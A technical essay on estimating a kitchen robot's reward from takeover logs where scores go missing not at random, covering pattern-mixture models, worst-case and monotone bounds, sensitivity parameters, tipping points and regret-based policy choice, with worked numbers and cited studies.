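Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that the counterpart always fits the observed data equally well. Their proof constructs it in three steps:

1. Fit any model in which the data are missing not at random.
2. Rewrite it in pattern-mixture form, which separates the distribution of the missing values from everything the data can check.
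3. Replace that distribution with the one that would hold if the data were missing at random.

The replacement also integrates to 1, so the likelihood doesn't change. For the kitchen robot, a selection model with a mean of 4.0 and a correlation of 0.8 predicts a 16% takeover rate and takeover scores averaging 5.22. Its counterpart makes the same predictions, so both models would fit ten million more moments equally well. But the counterpart gives moments without a takeover the same distribution of scores as the takeovers, which makes the overall mean 5.22 instead of 4.0.

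Heckman's significance test for selection bias doesn't contradict this, because the test assumes normal errors and the counterpart usually doesn't belong to any standard family of distributions. The test can reject missingness at random only for an analyst who is already confident that the errors are normal.

A survey before Slovenia's 1990 independence vote shows how much estimates can depend on the choice. Many people answered "don't know" when asked whether they supported independence or would attend the vote. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens, 2008) compares four models that assume these answers were missing not at random. All four fit the observed answers perfectly, but their estimates of the share who would attend and vote yes were 74%, 76%, 82% and 87%. The four models have the same missing-at-random counterpart, which gave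 89%, close to the actual result of 88.5%.

Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using a missing-at-random model as the main analysis. That is reasonable for similar surveys, but it is only one case, and takeovers differ from it. When a supervisor steps in because the robot is doing badly, there is a direct reason to doubt that the scores are missing at random. In the kitchen example, the corresponding missing-at-random model gives the wrong answer.

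### Sequences of moments

So far each moment has been in one of two patterns. In a real log, the pattern is the whole sequence of takeovers and non-interventions in an episode. An episode of 50 moments has 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) possible patterns, so few episodes will share one.

Earlier outcomes also affect later takeovers. If a supervisor becomes stricter after giving the robot a bad score, the scores can still be missing at random, because the log contains the cause. If they become stricter after a run of unscored clumsy moments, the cause is missing from the log too. The second case is probably more common, because people react to accumulated errors and most moments have no score.

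Statisticians developed restrictions for sequences mainly to deal with patients who drop out of medical studies. A comparable robot study might ask for a score at three checkpoints in each delivery, with some supervisors giving up partway through. Suppose one supervisor scored only the first checkpoint. In *Strategies to Fit Pattern-Mixture Models*, Molenberghs and colleagues describe three ways to fill in the second score, each using deliveries with a similar first score:

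- The complete-case restriction borrows from deliveries with all three scores.
- The neighbouring-case restriction borrows from deliveries with exactly two scores.
- The available-case restriction borrows from both, and is equivalent to assuming that the scores are missing at random.

Takeover data are harder to model because scores go missing and later resume. Cheng and colleagues faced this problem in the records of 8,663 diabetes patients, who often missed a quarterly blood test and came back for a later one. Only 5% had all five measurements from the first year, though 48% had the last one. Healthier patients tended to skip tests, much as a robot goes unscored when it is doing well. Among patients with complete records, 45% had their blood sugar under control in the last two quarters. Borrowing information from every patient with the relevant measurements raised the estimate to between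 53% and 58%, depending on the method.

Estimating a separate delta for each sequence is hopeless. *A Bayesian framework for health economic evaluation in studies with missing data* advises asking experts which of the many possible parameters matter most. For takeovers, one sensible division is between non-interventions just before a takeover, when trouble has probably begun, and all the others. Suppose 14% of the kitchen robot's moments come just before a takeover and have a delta of 0.2, while the remaining 70% have a delta of 1.7. The overall mean is

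5.22 − 0.14 × 0.2 − 0.70 × 1.7 = 4.0

Supervisors may find these two deltas easier to judge than a single average over such different moments.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

The closest worked example to takeovers concerns ratings of chatbot replies. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) estimate the share of replies that are good when dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. They took 20,000 replies from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and counted the 62.5% that scored 7 or more as good. They then sorted the replies by topic, hid the scores, and simulated users who rated only some of the replies.

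In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. Users rated about 17% of replies, close to the kitchen robot's takeover rate, and only 26% of those ratings were positive. In pattern-mixture terms, about 70% of the unrated replies must have been good, so delta was about −44 percentage points.

The ratings alone don't determine what share of replies are good. Suppose 5% of replies to questions on one topic get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. This could happen if half of the replies are good and 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users respond, or if 70% are good and the response rates are about 7% and 33%. Each topic provides two observed rates but has three unknowns: the share of good replies and the two response rates.

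Morandi and Viswanathan used prior beliefs about how users respond to break the tie. Their best model assumed that roughly 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with considerable uncertainty about both figures. The table shows errors in percentage points at different strengths of selection.

| Maximum response ratio, dissatisfied to satisfied | Average of ratings | Reweighting by topic | Priors on response rates |
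|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The abstract gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the errors in the detailed results start at 2.5 points. At a ratio of 10, four models without informative priors were off by 22 to 33 points. The informed model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points throughout. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, it did much worse than the plain average because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

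A model's fit to held-out data did not show whether its estimate was accurate. In the main test, the informed model and a simpler one predicted those data almost equally well, although the simpler model's estimate was off by 26 points. In 50 further simulations, the informed model's 95% intervals always contained the true value, but they were typically 40 points wide, and its estimate was too low in 45 of the 50.

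The test also favoured the priors, because the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from between 2% and 12%, which averages exactly the 7% that the model assumed. For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the observed rating counts, assuming for simplicity that about half of all replies are good. But with that assumption, the priors and the counts together imply 50% again, whatever the true quality. The wide priors reduce this circularity but don't remove it.

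The study simulated selection throughout and used a language model to supply the "true" quality. Its method combines a selection model with weighting by topic, so the study doesn't test delta adjustment itself. Ratings are also simpler than takeovers, because a thumbs-down doesn't change the reply, whereas a takeover changes the rest of the episode. The equivalent prior for takeovers would describe how often supervisors step in when the robot is doing well and when it is doing badly. Estimating those rates would require scores for some of the moments when supervisors didn't step in.

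## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst who has no scores for non-interventions can't estimate the mean shortfall from the log, but can rule out some values. The values consistent with the log and the stated assumptions make up the identified set. This set can be very wide at first, and each added assumption narrows it.

### Worst-case bounds

The kitchen supervisor's scale runs from 0 to 10. The lowest possible mean comes from assuming that the robot was perfect at every unscored moment, and the highest from assuming that it was as bad as the scale allows:

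lowest mean = 0.16 × 5.22 + 0.84 × 0 = 0.84

highest mean = 0.16 × 5.22 + 0.84 × 10 = 9.24

*Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) derived this bound for any outcome with a known range. The bound's width is the length of the scale times the share of outcomes that are missing, so the kitchen robot's is 10 × 0.84, or 8.4. Manski's example was a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985. Six months later they found 64 of them, and 21 of those 64 had a home. The share of the original 106 with a home was therefore between 20%, if none of the missing men had one, and 59%, if all of them did. Relative to its scale, this range is much narrower than the kitchen robot's because only 40% of the outcomes were missing.

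*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) proves that such bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data. A better algorithm therefore can't narrow the kitchen robot's bounds without new data or assumptions.

The mean shortfall has an upper bound only because the scale has a maximum score, even for a ruined laptop. The share of moments with a shortfall above a given score would have an upper bound even without that maximum, as Manski points out for outcomes in general. About 61% of the kitchen takeovers have a shortfall above 5, so between 10% and 94% of all moments do, and the true share is 16%.

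Comparisons between situations are even less certain, because the widths of their intervals add up. With takeover rates of 50% for glass cups and 16% for plastic, the mean shortfall is between 2.32 and 7.32 for glass and between 0.84 and 9.24 for plastic. The robot could be anywhere from 6.9 points worse with plastic to 6.5 points worse with glass.

### Assuming that takeovers are worse on average

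A natural next assumption is that the robot does no worse on average when the supervisor leaves it alone than when they take over. Non-interventions then average at most 5.22, so the upper bound on the overall mean falls from 9.24 to 5.22. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, call the general form of this assumption monotone treatment selection and note that their results also apply to missing outcomes.

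The assumption could be false if supervisors miss slow or hidden failures. Suppose the kitchen robot sometimes drips coffee behind itself, where the supervisor can't see, and each dripping moment has a shortfall of 9. If the other non-interventions average 3.77, the assumption fails only when more than 28% of non-interventions are dripping moments. But if the scale were open-ended and a missed disaster had a shortfall of 1,000, one disaster in about 700 non-interventions would be enough.

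The assumption is also more likely to fail in particular situations than overall. Takeovers may be rare in a corner of the kitchen that the supervisor can't see, however badly the robot behaves there. The assumption can also fail if the supervisor has instructions to leave a failing robot alone.

Other weak assumptions can narrow the range further:

- **Harder situations are no better.** In the earlier variant with 48% takeovers near electronics and 8% elsewhere, the worst-case bounds are 2.88 to 8.08 near electronics and 0.28 to 9.48 elsewhere. If the robot is at least as bad near electronics, its mean elsewhere can't exceed 8.08 either. The top of the overall range falls from 9.20 to 8.08. Manski and Pepper warn that estimates of such bounds tend to be too narrow in small samples, because they pick the smallest or largest of several noisy numbers.
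- **The joystick's distance doesn't affect the robot.** If a randomly assigned closer joystick raises the takeover rate to 30% and lowers the average score to 4.93, the true mean must lie within the bounds for both distances. Together with the assumption that takeovers are worse on average, this gives a range of 1.48 to 4.93, without a normal curve.
- **Some inattention is random.** *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) studies data in which only some of the missing outcomes are missing for reasons tied to their values. Suppose a camera shows that the kitchen supervisor was looking away half of the time, for reasons unrelated to the robot. Takeovers then make up 32% of the watched moments, and the worst-case range narrows from 0.84–9.24 to 1.67–8.47.

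### Stronger assumptions

None of these ranges is narrow enough for most decisions. The table adds limits on delta (the average difference between takeovers and non-interventions) and on the correlation between the shortfall and the supervisor's inclination to take over. These limits are invented, as is the example.

| Assumption | Range for the mean shortfall |
|---|---|
| Scores lie between 0 and 10 | 0.84 to 9.24 |
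| Non-interventions are no worse on average | 0.84 to 5.22 |
| Delta is between 0.5 and 2 | 3.54 to 4.80 |
| Correlation is between 0.5 and 0.9, with normal errors and a standard deviation of 1 | 3.85 to 4.46 |
| Correlation is 0.8, with the same errors | 4.00 |

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) restates the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" from earlier work, which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Readers can stop at the last row whose assumption they believe. Someone who has never watched a supervisor at work might stop at the second row, while someone with good audit data from a similar robot might accept the third or fourth.

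The correlation row assumes that the standard deviation of all shortfalls is 1, but the log gives only the standard deviation at takeovers, which is 0.70 because selection has narrowed the spread. If the analyst used 0.70 for all moments, correlations from 0.5 to 0.9 would give means from 4.26 to 4.69, a range that excludes the true value of 4.0. *Uncertainty intervals for multilevel models with missing not at random data* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk in setting its sensitivity parameters partly from estimates that assume the data are missing at random.

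It would be better to choose, for each correlation, the overall standard deviation that reproduces the observed 0.70. This gives 0.78 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.18 for a correlation of 0.9. The range for the mean then becomes 3.60 to 4.62. This range is almost as wide as the one from delta, so much of the apparent precision in the fourth row came from assuming that the spread was known.

### Tipping points

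Often the analyst needs only to know which side of a limit the mean is on. Suppose the engineers will retrain the kitchen robot if its mean shortfall exceeds 4.5. Setting the delta formula equal to 4.5 gives

delta = (5.22 − 4.5) / 0.84 = 0.86

The tipping point is a delta of 0.86, below which the robot needs retraining and above which it doesn't. The engineers therefore only have to judge whether non-interventions are at least 0.86 points better than takeovers, which is easier than estimating delta exactly. In the earlier elicitation example, supervisors put delta at 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If their uncertainty is normally distributed, there is about a 10% chance that the robot needs retraining.

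An analyst can also find a tipping point for the correlation. If the standard deviation is fixed at 1, the tipping point is 0.47, just below the assumed range of 0.5 to 0.9, so the decision not to retrain looks safe. If the standard deviation is matched to the takeover scores, the tipping point rises to 0.58, inside the range, and the decision looks fragile. Whether the decision looks robust therefore depends on how the analyst sets the standard deviation, even with the same log and the same range of correlations.

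Medical statisticians use similar checks. *A monotone data augmentation algorithm for longitudinal data analysis* (Tang, 2019) treats a trial result as robust if it remains significant under a conservative assumption about patients who dropped out. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) recommends reporting the correlations at which an effect stops being significant. It suggests judging how large a correlation is plausible by leaving out the strongest recorded variable and seeing how much the result changes. An analyst of takeovers could do this by hiding, for example, the cup's material from the model.

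### The odds-ratio model

The marginal sensitivity model, another common way to set a range, limits how much the odds of a takeover can depend on the shortfall once the analyst has accounted for the log. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) For some factor Λ of at least 1, the model requires

1/Λ ≤ (odds of a takeover given X and Y) / (odds of a takeover given X alone) ≤ Λ

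where X is the log's record of the moment and Y is the shortfall. A factor of 1 means that the scores are missing at random. By Bayes' rule, the middle term equals p(Y | X, takeover) / p(Y | X, no takeover). Any given shortfall can therefore be at most Λ times as common among non-interventions as among takeovers with the same log entries, and at least 1/Λ times as common.

Suppose a reviewer finds that 80% of takeovers were warranted and 20% were not, and Λ is 2. The share of unwarranted cases can double or halve, so if the supervisor had taken over at the other moments, between 10% and 40% of those takeovers would have been unwarranted. The remaining 60% to 90% would have been warranted. (A related model compares warranted moments directly with unwarranted ones. With the same factor, it gives a range of 67% to 89%.)

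This conclusion is hard to believe because it implies that the supervisor stood by at more than half of the moments that called for a takeover. It results from centring the range on missingness at random, under which 80% of the unscored moments would warrant a takeover, the same share as among the scored ones. That centre may suit a survey whose interviewers lost touch with people for mundane reasons, but it is a poor choice for takeovers because supervisors are trying to step in at the bad moments.

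A larger factor doesn't solve the problem, because Λ has to be 8 to include the possibility that only 10% of non-interventions warranted a takeover, and the range then runs from 10% to 97.5%. Numerical scores have the same problem. If the takeover scores are roughly normally distributed, a factor of 2 puts the kitchen robot's overall mean between about 4.9 and 5.5, which excludes the true mean of 4.0. Under the supervisor's actual rule, the odds of a takeover at a shortfall of 6 are 28 times the average odds, and they keep rising at higher shortfalls.

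A better approach is to centre the range on a takeover model. Suppose the analyst believes that the supervisor catches 60% of the moments that warrant a takeover. Warranted takeovers make up 0.16 × 0.80, or 12.8%, of all moments, so about 21% of all moments warrant one. About 10% of non-interventions therefore warranted a takeover. Allowing this share to be as little as half or as much as twice the model's estimate gives a range of 5% to 20%. This approach is derived from the odds-ratio model, and no published study of takeovers appears to have tested it.

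The range now depends on the 60%, which can't be estimated from the log. Researchers could measure it by having the robot make scripted mistakes with an empty cup and counting how often the supervisor steps in. People may behave differently when nothing can spill, so researchers would still need the factor of 2. *Uncertainty intervals for multilevel models with missing not at random data* also uses an asymmetric range. It considers only correlations from 0 to 0.5, because people with declining memory are probably more likely to leave a study. For takeovers, even 0 seems too low a starting point, because it would mean the data are missing at random.

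### Too few data and the wrong kind of data

A range for delta does not account for sampling error in the scores. *Inference for partial correlation when data are missing not at random* (2017) distinguishes an ignorance region, which contains every value that would be possible with unlimited data, from an uncertainty region, which also accounts for sampling error. One way to build an uncertainty region is to calculate a confidence interval for each value of the sensitivity parameter and combine the intervals.

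The table does this for the kitchen robot, with delta between 0.5 and 2. For simplicity, it treats the takeovers as independent and the takeover rate as known.

| Scored takeovers | Range from delta alone | Range with 95% sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.54 to 4.80 | 3.40 to 4.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.54 to 4.80 | 3.50 to 4.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.54 to 4.80 | 3.53 to 4.81 |

Even with only 100 scores, more than four fifths of the width comes from delta. After 1,000, collecting more takeovers would barely reduce the width, although an ordinary confidence interval would keep shrinking and might give the impression of progress.

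Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, make the same point about surveys, where adding respondents at the same response rate does not solve the problem of nonresponse. Only a different kind of data or a further assumption can reduce it. For takeovers, the most useful new data are random audits of non-interventions. Dominitz and Manski also doubt that machine learning as currently practised will handle missing data better than people do. Even a more capable future learner with only the log would face the same limit as a statistician. It could do better only with outside knowledge, such as how supervisors behave in other kitchens.

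### From a mean to reward weights

A robot usually needs weights on features rather than one overall mean. Suppose the learned reward includes a penalty for carrying glass instead of plastic, equal to the difference between the two mean shortfalls. If delta is between 0.5 and 2 for each material, then

glass: 4.64 − 0.50 × delta, or 3.64 to 4.39

plastic: 5.22 − 0.84 × delta, or 3.54 to 4.80

The penalty for glass could be anywhere from −1.16 to 0.85, so the log doesn't determine its sign. If the analyst assumes that delta is the same for both materials, the range narrows to −0.41 to 0.10. That assumption is slightly wrong in the example, where the true deltas are 1.28 and 1.45, but the range still includes the true penalty of 0.

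With a shared delta, the possible pairs of means form a line along which the glass and plastic means rise together. Reporting the two ranges separately would suggest that a robot could average 3.64 with glass and 4.80 with plastic, which no shared delta allows. Molinari uses the term "outer region" for a set that contains all the possible values and some impossible ones. Outer regions are easier to calculate, but they overstate the uncertainty. A learner with dozens of weights should therefore keep the combinations of weights that are jointly possible, instead of a separate range for each weight.

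If the learner estimates its weights by linear regression on scores and uses delta to fill in the missing scores, each weight changes linearly with delta, so the analyst only needs to calculate the weights at the ends of delta's range. Rewards inferred from choices with a Boltzmann model don't change linearly, so the analyst should refit the reward at many values of delta. In the earlier example of steering round the laptop or slowing down, delta values of 1 and 2 implied that the supervisor would have steered at 63% and 42% of all moments, respectively. If those moments all offered the same choice, the Boltzmann model would give steering a reward 0.52 higher than slowing down when delta is 1, and 0.31 lower when delta is 2.

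### Choosing a policy

Once the analyst has a set of possible rewards, the robot still has to act. Pronovost and colleagues measured how much policies that avoid takeovers can differ under one true reward, whereas here the policies are known and the reward varies.

The analyst should compare policies under one possible reward at a time. Suppose the log shows only that each second near the laptop lowers the supervisor's reward by between 1 and 5 points. A route with 0.2 seconds near the laptop loses between 0.2 and 1.0 points, and one with 0.3 seconds loses between 0.3 and 1.5. The two ranges overlap, but the first route is better under every possible reward. Dominitz and Manski describe a near consensus that decision makers should discard options that are never better and sometimes worse than another.

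When neither policy is better under every possible reward, the analyst needs a rule for choosing. One option is the worst-case rule, which is to choose the policy whose lowest possible reward is highest. For the kitchen robot, this is the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall. The regret rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum loss relative to the best alternative under the same reward.

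These rules can give different results. Suppose the robot can choose which cups to carry, and the analyst assumes only that takeovers are worse on average within each material.

| Choice | Possible mean shortfall | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only glass | 2.32 to 4.64 | 3.80 |
| Only plastic | 0.84 to 5.22 | 2.90 |
| 43% glass, 57% plastic | 1.48 to 4.97 | 1.65 |

The worst-case rule selects glass because 4.64 is lower than 5.22. The regret rule selects plastic because the robot might be nearly perfect with it, and choosing glass would forgo that performance. If the robot can divide its work between the two materials, the regret rule selects a mixture, which Manski's 2026 paper compares to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. A mixture also produces takeover data for both materials.

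If the analyst instead accepts a delta between 0.5 and 2, both rules choose glass when the robot has to pick one material. In this example, the assumption about the missing scores matters at least as much as the choice of rule.

When a learner infers rewards from behaviour, the worst-case rule can also depend on a constant that the data don't determine. In episodes of fixed length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect choices, but it can change which reward looks worst, and therefore which policy the rule selects. The constant cancels out of regret, which compares policies under the same reward. The scale of each reward still matters, so the analyst has to set the units first. The worst-case rule may still be preferable for a robot that could cause irreversible damage, as long as the rewards share a meaningful zero point.

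The engineers can also use regret to decide whether to retrain the robot. With a delta between 0.5 and 2, the mean could be as much as 0.30 above the limit of 4.5 or as much as 0.96 below it. If each point of error does the same harm in either direction, leaving the robot alone has the smaller maximum regret. If leaving a bad robot in service does more than 3.2 times as much harm per point as retraining a good one, the engineers should retrain the robot.

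Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which evaluates or trains policies on logged behaviour, also use odds-ratio limits to find policies that do well under a range of assumptions. Their methods usually address unrecorded causes of the logged actions, and usually assume that the log contains the reward for every action taken. The kitchen robot's takeover log lacks the reward at 84% of moments, so the analysis needs a limit on how rewards go missing as well as one on how actions are chosen.

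### Are wide or chosen ranges useful?

Statisticians have long complained that worst-case bounds are too wide. Manski (2026) recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later judged the results too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment often include zero, so they can't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

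This complaint is correct for the kitchen robot's retraining decision, because a range of 0.84 to 9.24 doesn't show whether the mean shortfall is above or below the limit of 4.5. But the bounds can settle more extreme cases. If the supervisor took over at 60% of moments and gave them an average score of 8, the mean shortfall would be at least 4.8, and the engineers should retrain the robot whatever happened at the other moments. The width of the bounds also shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions, which readers couldn't see from a report that gave only 4.0.

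*Instrumental Variables* (2014) makes the more persuasive criticism that reporting bounds alone can leave out things the data do show. Two studies can have the same bounds even though only one has clear evidence of an effect in some group. The paper suggests reporting the evidence for that group along with the bounds. In the joystick experiment, the log shows that the extra takeovers had an average shortfall of 4.60, and an analyst should report this alongside the range for all moments.

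The other common objection is that the answer can depend on the range the analyst chooses. This is true, and an analyst who wanted to avoid retraining could start the range for delta at 0.9. But a single estimate also depends on a choice. Averaging only the takeover scores assumes a delta of 0, and few people who do this defend that assumption. *Inference for Non-random Samples* (Copas and Li, 1997) varies the degree of non-randomness instead of assuming it is zero, and finds that the evidence for treatment effects weakens, sometimes substantially.

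Engineers can make the choice of range less arbitrary by agreeing on it before they see which decision it supports. They can also publish the tipping point so that readers can apply their own judgement. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* recommends using subject knowledge or data to set the limits, and plotting the results over a grid of values. If two engineers still disagree about whether delta is above 0.86, they can score a random sample of non-interventions to find out.
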